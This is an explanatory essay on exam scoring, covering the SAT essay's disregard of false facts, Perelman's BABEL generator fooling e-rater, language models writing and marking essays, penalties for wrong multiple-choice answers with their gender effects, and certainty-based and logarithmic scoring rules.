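STOC received 1,665 submissions for 2027. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members, and more if several reviewers watch the same video. Making the videos also takes authors time. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The STOC Video* that a video for an earlier paper took half a week to make, although it was much more polished than the new rules require.

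Questioning each of Wollongong's 225 law students for five minutes would take almost 19 hours, not counting scheduling. A written follow-up in the same exam takes far less time. Mazur allows about a minute for a short conceptual question in lectures, because with more time students might fall back on equations instead of thinking. A question like the one about the bulbs is also very quick to mark. The main work is writing new questions, since next year's students may memorise the answers to this year's.

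A penalty takes no extra exam time, but it makes marking slower and may lead students to leave out correct points. It also does nothing about a vague essay like Metzger's or a calculation done from a memorised recipe. If the examiner asks a follow-up question instead, a student can write down a half-remembered point without risking marks, and the examiner can find out later whether they understand it. But some students who understand the subject will get nervous when asked in person and answer badly.

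Follow-up questions are much easier to arrange for AI models, because a model can answer hundreds of them without a scheduled meeting. Deciding which answers are right takes more work. Mancoridis and colleagues needed thousands of labels, many of them from paid experts, while Beger and colleagues could score their puzzles with programs. An examiner who has only a finished text and can't question its author has to choose a marking rule instead.

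A teacher could also combine the two and save most of the time. Suppose 20 of the 225 law scripts have high marks but contain a serious false statement. Questioning each of those students for five minutes would take less than two hours. A student who corrects the statement straight away probably made a slip, while one who defends it gives the teacher a much better reason to take marks off.

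## The SAT essay, whose markers were told to ignore false facts

High-school students take the SAT, a US college entrance test, nearly three million times a year (Balf, 2014, *The Story Behind the SAT Overhaul*), so the College Board, the non-profit that runs it, can't question them one by one. In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the test and told the markers not to penalise false facts.

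### Scoring the writing

Students wrote about a broad question they hadn't seen before, such as whether secrecy is good or bad. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw describe the scoring in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a College Board study. Two trained markers each gave the essay a score from 1 to 6, for a total out of 12. If the markers differed by more than one point, an expert decided. The scale was holistic, meaning that each marker scored the essay as a whole instead of adding up points from a marking key. Markers considered how well the student had developed a point of view, organised the essay, chosen evidence and used language.

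According to Oberlin College's *Testing the SAT*, one applicant for a job marking SAT essays learned that markers had to score 220 essays in a day of eight to ten hours, or one every two to three minutes.

*SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) quotes the official guide for markers: "You are scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts." The guide's examples of errors that needn't matter include writing that the American Revolution began in 1842, or that *Anna Karenina* is an upbeat play by the French author Joseph Conrad. (The Revolution began in 1775, and *Anna Karenina* is a tragic Russian novel by Leo Tolstoy.) One of the College Board's sample essays, with a perfect 6, stated that the Civil War began with two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The war began in early 1861, with a bombardment of about 4,000 shots and shells.

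The College Board's reason, as reported in Salon's *Testing, testing*, was that the essay tested writing, not knowledge of history, literature or science. This is reasonable, since the students couldn't look anything up and a marker with two or three minutes couldn't check much. Penalising false facts would have favoured students who happened to remember dates. It might also have lowered the marks of some of the best writers, since in one set of history essays the better ones contained more errors.

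But the rule was more generous to false statements than ordinary positive marking, which gives them no credit. The SAT essay had no answer key, and markers gave credit for examples that supported the student's point of view, so an invented example could earn as much as a true one. Metzger lacked facts about Gorer's book and wrote his answer to avoid needing them, but on the SAT he could have made some up. The test's multiple-choice questions, by contrast, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

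Karin Klein, a journalist who trained as a marker, describes the effect in *How I Gamed the SAT* (Los Angeles Times). Klein kept stopping at preposterous claims, including one that better-kept secrets would have prevented the Iraq war, and had to remember that essays didn't need a factual basis. Extra examples raised scores even when they added nothing to the argument.

### Length and scores

Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the essay's best-known critic. He collected the scored samples that the College Board had published: 15 in a booklet for schools, 23 on its website and 16 that it used to train markers. In an interview on Connecticut Public (2005), he said he had realised he could score some of them before reading them. The shortest samples, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman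 said that anyone who graded by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time". He also guessed the scores of ten samples without reading them and got them all right.

Kobrin and colleagues then counted the words in 2,820 real essays from the first three sittings. The correlation between length and total score was 0.62, and length explained 39% of the variation in scores. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across six essay questions. One student got 11 out of 12 with only 220 words.

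These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. When Kobrin and colleagues predicted the total score from the number of words, the typical error was 1.36 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, such a prediction would come within one point of the total about 54% of the time. Because the total adds two markers' scores, coming within one point is roughly as precise as naming the right score out of six. Someone who guessed the average score for every essay would come that close about 44% of the time. So length helped to predict real scores, but with far less than 90% accuracy.

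The choice of essays probably explains much of the difference. The College Board published samples to illustrate every score from 1 to 6, while most real essays were in the middle of the scale, with an average total of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If the samples were spread evenly over the six scores, the standard deviation would be about 3.4, and the same relationship between length and score would produce a correlation of about 0.85 instead of 0.62. That is still too low to predict scores from length correctly 90% of the time. The correlation may have been higher still among the samples because the College Board had a reason to choose typical essays and leave out unusual ones, such as brilliant short essays, and because hurried markers would have disagreed more about ordinary essays than experts did about the samples.

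Perelman may therefore have been right about the samples but wrong about the test. The samples still mattered, because students and markers used them to learn what a good essay looked like. One student who took the test that May told Salon that she and her friends had heard about Perelman's findings on the way there, "so we all tried to write as much as possible".

Neither figure shows that markers rewarded length itself. Students with more to say tend to write more, and so do students who write fluently. Developing a point of view, one of the things markers looked for, also takes some words. To separate length from quality, Kobrin and colleagues suggested an experiment with essays that shared a topic and examples and differed only in length.

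Markers may have given some credit to essays that merely looked longer. In the researchers' own data, essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4, and those that didn't averaged 5.3. After they adjusted for word count, the gap shrank to 7.2 against 6.5. If two essays have the same word count and only one reaches the second page, the main difference is likely to be the size of the handwriting or the spacing. But the adjustment treats every extra word as equally valuable, so it may not have removed the whole effect of word count.

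### Coaching students to make things up

Perelman also tested how well a student could score using false facts. According to WORLD's *Writes of passage*, he coached an 18-year-old who got 5 out of 6 for an essay full of historical errors. Orzel's *More Problems with SAT Writing Test* reproduces a paragraph in which the student claimed that American businesses were competing with Russian merchants in the 1930s and that this competition drove the country into the Depression. The student then credited "Franklin Delenor Roosevelt" with ending the Depression by calling for cooperation.

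This error is more serious than a wrong date, because the student's whole argument that cooperation works better than competition depended on the invented history. The guide allowed for errors "that do not affect the quality" of the essay, so a marker could perhaps have counted this one against the student, but only after noticing in a single quick reading that the whole argument depended on it.

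Later, Perelman coached 16 students who were retaking the test after mediocre essay scores. According to Balf, Perelman told them to include details but not to worry about accuracy, so they could write that the War of 1812 began in 1945. He also told them to use fancy words such as "plethora" and "myriad", and two or three quotations chosen in advance, whether or not these were relevant. Perelman said that 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile.

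He had no comparison group. Students who retake a test after a bad result usually improve a little anyway, although that wouldn't normally put nearly all of them in the top tenth. His advice also combined several tactics, so we can't tell from the result how much the false facts contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from better writing. In a College Board experiment, nine hours of coaching raised weak writers' scores by an average of 3 points out of 12, and Inside Higher Ed reports that these students also did better on ordinary college essays.

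A tutor at the test-preparation company Applerouth went to a greater extreme, in an essay described in the company's *In Praise of Folly*. He put John F. Kennedy in a Saxon war council that was deciding whether to invade Lilliput, and had Barack Obama share a Basque prison cell with Winston Churchill. He got 12 out of 12. The markers may well have noticed such obvious errors, but they were following their instructions, and the tutor could presumably write well. His score is good evidence that false facts didn't lower the mark, but not that they could earn a high mark for a badly written essay.

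### How the essay ended

David Coleman, who was about to become president of the College Board, read about Perelman's research and invited him to a meeting in July 2012, where they talked for two hours. Perelman didn't object to the test including an essay, but he thought it absurd to ask people to write on demand about something they had never considered. He also told Coleman that tutors had students memorise an all-purpose essay and adapt it to the question. Florence Nightingale was a popular example.

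In March 2014 Coleman announced a redesigned test. From spring 2016 the essay was optional and had a separate score. Students read a passage and explained how its author built an argument. According to the College Board, a successful essay shows an understanding of the passage and uses evidence from it. Facts were much easier to check because the marker had the same passage as the student. The marker could find out whether a quotation was invented, and a memorised paragraph about Florence Nightingale was unlikely to help.

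The College Board announced in January 2021 that it would drop the essay after June of that year, except for some tests that schools give during the school day, according to PrepScholar's *SAT Essay Scoring*.

### Nonsense that scored a 6

People marked the SAT essay, but other tests also used software, such as e-rater, which the testing company ETS developed. On the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, ETS has a person and e-rater each mark every essay. If the two scores are close, the candidate gets their average. Otherwise a second person marks the essay.

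The versions of e-rater that Perelman criticised measured features such as grammatical errors, the length and rarity of the words, and the number and length of the paragraphs, without working out what the essay meant. ETS weighted each feature so that the total would match human scores on earlier essays as closely as possible. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging how well read someone is by the size of their library, which often works but fails when the books were bought as decoration.

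In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), to produce essays that had these features but no meaning. They met once a week and finished it in four weeks. The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL appears to fill slots in ready-made sentence patterns with those keywords and a stock of long, rare words. For example, the words "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" occur both in an essay about holidays and in one about education. ETS researchers say that BABEL builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from rules of grammar. The results look like sentences but include nonsensical questions such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

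Unlike Hanson's babblers, BABEL doesn't even put together words that belong together, but all four scoring programs Perelman could get access to gave its essays high scores. He submitted 38 to an ETS practice site for the GRE, where e-rater gave them all at least 4 out of 6 and gave 16 of them a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had 950 to 999 words. Perelman had made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. The shuffling can't have improved the argument, so this is much clearer evidence of a reward for length than the SAT correlation, although he didn't report a controlled comparison of short and long versions.

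### The detector

ETS researchers repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version gave lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers still considered them much too high. They attributed the scores to the essays' varied sentences, few mechanical errors and sophisticated vocabulary, which e-rater adds up without checking whether the combination is normal.

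The researchers then used the odd combination to build a detector. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on e-rater's measurements of BABEL essays and real ones. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set, because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its essays' scores on one measure didn't overlap with those of real essays. When the researchers ran the detector on about 435,000 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100. Human markers had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

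Perelman replied that ETS had solved "a problem that does not exist", since no candidate could use BABEL in an exam room. He had argued that candidates could memorise rare words and pad their essays, and the detector wouldn't catch those who did. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, and that nonsense mixed with sensible text would be harder to detect. They also cite an earlier ETS experiment in which software replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman considers 5% too small a change for the result to be conclusive, since it is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

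The study also took the more general approach of measuring how closely an essay's words were related in meaning. On four of the five exam tasks, even the most coherent BABEL essays were only about as coherent as the least coherent real ones. This measure comes closer to checking whether an essay makes sense, but it wouldn't help with false facts, because "American", "Revolution" and "1842" are about as closely related as they would be with the correct date.

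Perelman concluded that ETS should stop using e-rater for these tests immediately. His experiments show that e-rater could give a top score to a meaningless essay, but not that such an essay could get a top score on the real GRE, where a person would also read it. If an essay is sensible but shallow, though, the human marker's score may be too close to e-rater's to bring in a second person, and then e-rater's score counts for half.

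### Essays by AI models

Language models, unlike BABEL, can write essays that are fluent and make sense. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions. Both e-rater and professional GRE markers scored the essays, and the markers didn't know that AI had written them. The table shows average scores out of 6 for four of the models.

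| Model | Human markers | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater gave every model's essays higher scores than the human markers did. Its scores also differed less between good and bad essays. The human markers put GPT-4o almost three points above the oldest Llama model, but e-rater put it only 1.3 points above. Zhong and colleagues attribute e-rater's high scores to almost faultless language combined with "shallow meanings".

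In June 2026, ETS's research director Jiangang Hao, who co-wrote the study, argued in *AI-assisted Writing* that its findings don't show a flaw in e-rater (Hao, 2026). People who write accurate, well-organised prose often reason well too, so language was a useful sign of reasoning until people could have generative AI write their essays. Hao wants future scoring systems to put more weight on evidence and argument.

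This is close to Perelman's point about the library, although Hao draws a milder conclusion. Hao's defence is fair for supervised exams, where candidates can't use AI. But good language was already an unreliable sign of good reasoning in some cases. In 2012, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did. They offered one possible explanation, that coaching schools there had students memorise long passages that were grammatical and well organised but somewhat off topic.

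### AI models as markers

A language model can also mark essays, and unlike e-rater it can respond to what an essay says. The most detailed recent test is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the University of Cambridge. Students at three British universities volunteered 761 psychology essays they had written for real assessments. The researchers tried up to 27 versions of the instructions to find the best one for each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and had them mark the essays. They then combined the three models' marks and compared them with the original human marks.

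British universities group marks into bands, from a first down to a fail. The combined AI mark fell in the same band as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The overall figure was about 44%, since more than half of the essays came from Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge's summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, suggests that the range of marks explains the differences between universities. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where a marker who stays near the middle will often be right, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan.

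The models' marks did stay near the middle of the scale. On average, the models gave several marks too few to an essay that a person had marked at 75, and several too many to one marked at 50. A second human marker would probably have shown some of this pattern too, because unusually high marks are often partly the result of generous marking, and unusually low ones of harsh marking. But a second human's marks should be about as spread out as the first's. The models' marks had only 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university, so the models used the ends of the scale less than a second human would have.

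They also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences, and more wording that connects one idea to the next. Vocabulary had the strongest effect on the combined mark. These relationships were small, but the human marks had almost no relationship with the four features.

As with the SAT, a correlation doesn't prove that the models rewarded these features for their own sake. It is more likely here, though, because people and the models marked the same essays. If longer essays had been better, the human marks should have risen with length too. Unlike the SAT's human markers, the university markers didn't tend to give longer essays higher marks. This may be because they have more time and know the subject, although word limits may also have left less variation in length for them to respond to.

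Human marks are an imperfect standard too, because two people often disagree about an essay. At Cambridge, the AI marks agreed with the human marks about as well as OpRaise would expect a second human marker's to. The models agreed more with each other than with people, which suggests that averaging several models won't remove a preference they share. OpRaise recommends that a person always decide the final mark, and that universities test any new system on their own essays, because performance could improve quickly.

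The University of Cambridge's summary suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes" to detect errors. On a test like the SAT, a model could take only seconds to flag 1842 as the wrong start date for the American Revolution. Lack of time would no longer be a good reason to ignore false facts, but the examiner would still have to decide how many marks, if any, to deduct for each one.

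## Multiple-choice tests that subtract marks for wrong answers

Examiners who set multiple-choice tests have a standard formula that makes the penalty for a wrong answer just large enough that blind guessing gains nothing on average. The SAT's deduction of a quarter of a point per wrong answer followed this formula. The effects of such penalties are easier to study than those of penalties on essays, because a computer can count how many questions each candidate got right, got wrong or left blank.

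### The standard penalty

Suppose a question has *k* options. A correct answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses *L* marks, and a blank earns nothing. A candidate who picks at random has a 1/*k* chance of being right and a (*k* − 1)/*k* chance of being wrong, so the average value of the guess is

1/*k* − *L*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

This equals zero when *L* = 1/(*k* − 1). The penalty is therefore a whole mark on a true/false question, half a mark with three options, a third with four and a quarter with five.

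The earlier candidate knew 20 of 40 four-option questions, guessed the rest, and got 25 right and 15 wrong. The formula takes off 15/3 = 5 marks and leaves 20, the number of answers the candidate knew. But 20 blind guesses don't always produce five right answers. A candidate who knew the same 20 answers but guessed eight right would score 28 − 12/3 = 24, so the penalty doesn't remove the effect of luck.

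The penalty can change the order of the candidates only if some of them leave questions blank. If everyone answers every question, a wrong answer on this test puts a candidate 4/3 marks behind someone who got the question right, instead of one mark behind. All the gaps between scores grow by a third, but the order stays the same.

A candidate who can rule out some of the options should expect to gain from guessing. With five options and a penalty of a quarter of a mark, the averages are:

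| Options ruled out | Chance of guessing right | Average gain from a guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 0 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/16 of a mark |
| Two | 1/3 | 1/6 of a mark |
| Three | 1/2 | 3/8 of a mark |

More generally, a candidate whose answer has a probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) marks on average by giving it. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), the break-even confidence, which is 20% for a penalty of a quarter of a mark, 50% for one mark and 75% for three. Friedman's offer of 20% of the marks for a blank gives the same break-even confidence as a quarter-mark penalty, and the 25% at Illinois corresponds to a penalty of a third of a mark.

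### Why skipping doesn't pay

With the standard penalty, *L*/(1 + *L*) equals 1/*k*. A candidate's probabilities for the *k* options add up to 1, so the option they think most likely must have a probability of at least 1/*k*. Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that a candidate who wants the highest expected score therefore never gains by skipping a question. If all the options seem equally likely, answering and skipping have the same expected score, and otherwise answering is better.

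For many years, examiners usually told candidates not to guess if they were unsure, according to *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that candidates who ignored this instruction and guessed were likely to score higher than equally able candidates who obeyed it. Guessing raised their expected score whenever they could eliminate at least one wrong option.

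Some people also refuse to guess on principle. The blog post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student, Larry, who had moral objections to guessing on a true/false test, although the penalty was so mild that someone who guessed on thirty questions had only about a 2% chance of losing marks overall. On a later test with no penalty, Larry guessed on many questions. He said it wasn't really the same because this test had more options. The post's author suspected that he had really been afraid of losing points.

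The standard penalty therefore lowers the marks of people who are cautious, obedient or principled, even if they know as much as their classmates. Budescu and Bar-Hillel instead recommend number-right scoring, the multiple-choice version of positive marking, which counts only correct answers. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali call formula scoring "irrational" and treat its survival as a case of highly intelligent professionals using an inferior method.

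Their argument has limits, partly because candidates don't always want the highest expected score. Someone just above the pass mark with one question left should skip it if a wrong answer would make them fail, while someone just below should guess. The best scoring rule may also depend on the test's length. According to research described by the Paris School of Economics, examiners can measure ability most accurately on a short test by giving some credit for a blank, because a few answers from weak candidates are little evidence of what they know. On a long test, it's better to discourage blanks.

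### Chile drops its penalty

If caution affects scores, a penalty could disadvantage any group that is more cautious on average. Most of the research has compared men and women, because women are on average more risk-averse, meaning more inclined to avoid a gamble even if its average result is somewhat better than the safe option.

Researchers could study the effect of dropping a penalty across a whole country when Chile changed its university entrance exam, the PSU. The exam had taken off a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. In *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, the Council of Rectors, which represents Chilean universities, announced that this would end with the sitting on 1 and 2 December 2014, for students entering university in 2015. A 2013 evaluation by the consultants Pearson had recommended the change. The council wanted students to take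 the test without the pressure of deciding whether to skip a question, so that scores would reflect knowledge and skills "without the interference of other factors".

Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, used exam data to study the change. Women had skipped many more questions than men under the penalty, and removing it reduced this gap. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students and in maths, social science and chemistry. Selective universities choose from these high performers, so even a small change in their scores can affect who gets a place.

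A student who was 40% sure of an answer could expect 0.4 − 0.6/4 = 0.25 marks from giving it. On the 80-question test, a woman who skipped ten such questions would score 2.5 marks lower on average than an equally able man who answered them. After the reform, skipping lost even more marks, because each of those answers was now worth an average of 0.4. The reform could therefore help cautious students only if it led them to answer.

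The results for skipping are easier to interpret than those for scores. The official practice tests for that sitting also included changes to the curriculum, and new material could have affected men's and women's scores differently. A new syllabus seems much less likely to make women skip fewer questions relative to men. Later research also gives reason for caution about how much a penalty can explain. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* used data from students who applied between 2015 and 2020, after the penalty had gone, to compare the entrance exam with a test that had no bearing on admission. It lists attitudes to competition, self-confidence and time pressure among the possible reasons for a difference between the two tests.

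A laboratory experiment supports the finding about skipping. For *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Katherine Baldiga, who now publishes as Katherine Coffman, gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers carried a penalty. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one. The two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge. The participants had much less at stake than students taking a real entrance exam, but the Chilean results suggest that the same thing happens when the stakes are high.

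### Two experiments in Spain

A field experiment at a large Spanish university found that penalties for wrong answers did not disadvantage women. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (2016), Funk and Perrone divided a microeconomics final taken by more than 500 students into a part with penalties and a part without, and randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected whether students answered but not their overall scores. High-ability students did relatively better under the penalty, and more of them were women.

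This last result makes the experiment less reassuring. If the women were better at microeconomics on average, a penalty that favoured strong students would have helped them, which could have hidden some harm from their caution. The women at this university didn't lose out overall, but women might in a group where men and women had equal ability.

In *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) describe a much larger experiment at a maths contest in Madrid for pupils aged about 10 to 17. They analysed 9,906 tests from 2016 to 2018. Each test had 25 questions with five options, and a correct answer earned five points. On the first 13 questions, blanks and wrong answers both earned nothing. On the other 12, a blank earned one point, a fifth of the credit for a correct answer, so the break-even confidence was 20%, the same as with a quarter-mark penalty.

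Girls left more blanks than boys on both parts, and the difference nearly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.31 standard deviations, when blanks earned a point. Girls already ranked about 51 places behind boys on average, out of roughly 1,000 pupils, and the reward for blanks put them about ten places further back. The effect on skipping was stronger among the better pupils, as in Chile, and stronger among those aged 16 and 17 than among the youngest.

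The rewarded questions always came second, so tiredness might have affected the results. The researchers checked this with contests from 2013 to 2015, which used the same marking rule throughout, and found no such difference between the two parts. They also gave pupils a questionnaire in 2017 and 2018 and concluded that girls' greater risk aversion explained most of the difference in guessing.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel argue that a scoring rule can be gender-neutral only if it treats blanks and wrong answers alike. But in their data, girls left more blanks than boys even under such a rule, though a guess could not lower their score. Dropping the penalty for wrong answers may therefore reduce the effect of caution without eliminating it. Examiners could also tell candidates to answer every question.

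### Small effects in Turkey

Turkey's university entrance exam used the standard quarter-mark penalty too. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016), in *Hit or Miss*, studied students on the social science track who took it in 2002. Their data didn't include answers to individual questions, so they worked out from the scores how much students skipped.

Each section had 45 questions. A wrong answer earns no mark and loses a quarter of a mark, so a student who answers every question can only score 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on. A student who skips one question can score 44, 42.75, 41.5 and so on. The two sets of scores don't overlap near the top of the scale. If most students answer everything, far more of them will have scores in the first set than in the second. Akyol and colleagues used the size of this difference to estimate how sure students wanted to be before they answered.

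In an article for VoxEU, they report that a high-ability man would skip a question unless he was about 26% sure, and a high-ability woman unless she was about 27% sure. Both figures are above the 20% break-even confidence. The difference matters only when a student's confidence falls between the two figures, and even then, a woman who skips the question gives up only about 0.08 marks on average. Weaker students were less cautious, which makes sense because they couldn't apply anywhere with a score below a certain threshold.

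Akyol and colleagues then simulated the exam with other rules. Removing the penalty raised women's share of the top 5% of scorers only from 39.9% to 40.2% and made very little difference to how well the exam identified the most able students. According to the article, raising the penalty from a quarter of a mark to a whole mark improved accuracy about as much as lengthening the section from 45 to 70 questions. The abstract of the 2022 version of *Hit or miss* concludes that a higher penalty makes the exam more precise with minimal gender bias.

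This is the best argument for penalties in these studies, but it applies to a penalty of one mark, four times the standard size, which nobody tried on real students. With that penalty, candidates lose marks on average by answering when they are less than 50% sure, so they should skip those questions. The simulated students knew how likely their answers were to be right, but real students would have to estimate this, and some at Illinois found such estimates difficult.

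The small gender difference may also be specific to the social science track. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, used other Turkish admissions data and found that women on the quantitative track skipped significantly more questions than men, with no significant difference on the other tracks. Among the quantitative students, the gap was larger in maths and on harder questions, but men skipped more in literature. This could explain why the Madrid maths contest produced a clearer effect than Akyol and colleagues found. It also suggests that women are not uniformly more cautious than men, since the same people can be cautious in one subject and not in another.

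### Which exams still have penalties

Several large exams have dropped the penalty or never had one. The SAT dropped its penalty in March 2016. The ACT, its main rival in the US, doesn't have one, and neither do the GRE or the US medical licensing exam. Turkey and Finland have both used penalties in entrance exams. Spain's MIR exam, which doctors take to get a specialist training post, had one when Iriberri and Rey-Biel were writing in 2019. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) studied the 2019 exam and concluded that the women who would answer more questions without a penalty probably wouldn't be the highest scorers. In Chile, scores changed mainly for high performers.

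The evidence makes the standard penalty hard to justify. In the Turkish simulations, it added very little accuracy. The harm to women ranged from none to modest, but even a modest harm outweighs so small a gain. A heavier penalty could make scores more accurate, but it would also make them depend more on how well candidates judge their own knowledge. Some examiners measure that judgement directly.

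### Asking candidates how sure they are

University College London (UCL) introduced certainty-based marking for its medical students in 1994. Students answer each question and choose one of three levels of certainty. A higher level earns more marks if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. UCL used the scheme mainly for true/false questions, and the physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin explains it in *Confidence-Based Marking*. The table shows the average mark for three probabilities of being right.

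| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark if right | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Mark if wrong | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Average mark if 60% sure | **0.6** | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Average mark if 75% sure | 0.75 | **1.0** | 0.75 |
| Average mark if 90% sure | 0.9 | 1.6 | **2.1** |

For a probability *p* of being right, the average marks are:

- **Level 1:** *p*
- **Level 2:** 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2
- **Level 3:** 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6

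Level 2 is better than level 1 when 4*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3. Level 3 is better than level 2 when 9*p* − 6 is greater than 4*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 4/5. A student therefore does best by reporting their certainty honestly. They also have no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks.

Small changes to the numbers can ruin such a scheme. Gardner-Medwin describes a version with the same rewards but penalties of 1, 2 and 3. The average mark at each level is then the level multiplied by 2*p* − 1, so level 3 is always best if *p* is above 1/2, and not answering is best if *p* is below 1/2. A student who honestly chose level 1 when 60% sure would average 0.2 marks, while a classmate with the same knowledge who chose level 3 would average 0.6.

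### Whether certainty ratings improve an exam

The main evidence comes from 17 UCL medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) measured reliability by comparing students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.859 for scores that used certainty ratings and 0.814 for scores that only counted correct answers.

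Certainty-based scores may be more consistent because they also measure how well students judge their own certainty. Gardner-Medwin therefore checked how well the certainty-based score on one half of an exam predicted the number of correct answers on the other half. The correlation was 0.829, slightly higher than the 0.814 obtained when the number of correct answers was the predictor. So the ratings do help to measure ordinary knowledge, but much of the improvement in reliability disappears when the other half is scored only by correct answers.

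*Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013), a later analysis of 17 exams, reports similar results. Gardner-Medwin added a small bonus or deduction to the ordinary score, depending on how well students had distinguished their reliable answers from their uncertain ones. This improved reliability as much as adding 57% more questions, but raised the power to predict the ordinary score by only 16%. The 16% figure is more relevant to an examiner who mainly wants to know how many answers students can get right, and it is still a useful gain for an exam with no extra questions.

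The scheme also depends on calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they are 70% sure of will be correct. Most UCL students' accuracy matched their confidence at each certainty level. When it didn't, UCL's analysis raised their scores to what they would have earned by choosing the best level for their actual accuracy. Underconfidence led to an adjustment of more than 2% on 18% of papers, while overconfidence did so on only 3.1%.

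Gardner-Medwin found no significant difference between how 190 women and 141 men used the levels, in practice or in exams, and both groups were more cautious in exams. The lack of a gender difference contrasts with the results for skipping in Chile and Madrid, but the UCL students had practised a lot and seen how often they were right at each level. One told evaluators that "it can be quite a shock to get a -6". Students who first met the scheme in an exam might do worse.

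Practice with certainty ratings may not help students learn more, though. In the cell biology trial described in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, students liked the course better after using the ratings in practice tests, but their exam scores didn't improve. The scheme can also make results look much worse, because a UCL student who gets 80% of the answers right typically earns only about half of the maximum marks. Gardner-Medwin was puzzled that students took to the scheme so readily while so few teachers used it. Teachers can now use it in Moodle, a widely used online learning platform.

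### Logarithmic scoring

An examiner can ask for an exact probability for each option instead of offering three levels. Some courses in decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, set exams like this (Bickel, 2010, *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*). The examiner needs a rule that gives students the highest expected score when they state their true beliefs.

The logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct option. On a true/false question, the score could be 1 + log₂ *q*, where *q* is that probability. Complete confidence in the right answer earns one mark, and 50% earns nothing. To see why honesty is best, suppose a student believes a statement has a probability *p* of being true but writes down *q*. Their expected score is

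1 + *p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This rises as *q* increases up to *p* and falls after that, so the student does best by writing *p*.

The quadratic rule also rewards honesty, but it deducts marks in proportion to the square of the error. On the same scale, the score is 1 − 4(1 − *q*)².

| Probability given to the correct answer | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
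| 90% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.32 | −2.24 |
| 1% | −5.64 | −2.92 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | −3 |

The quadratic and logarithmic rules give similar scores until a student is very confident of something false. A student can lose at most three marks under the quadratic rule, but there is no limit under the logarithmic rule. A student who gives the correct answer a probability of zero under the logarithmic rule can't make up for it with any number of correct answers elsewhere.

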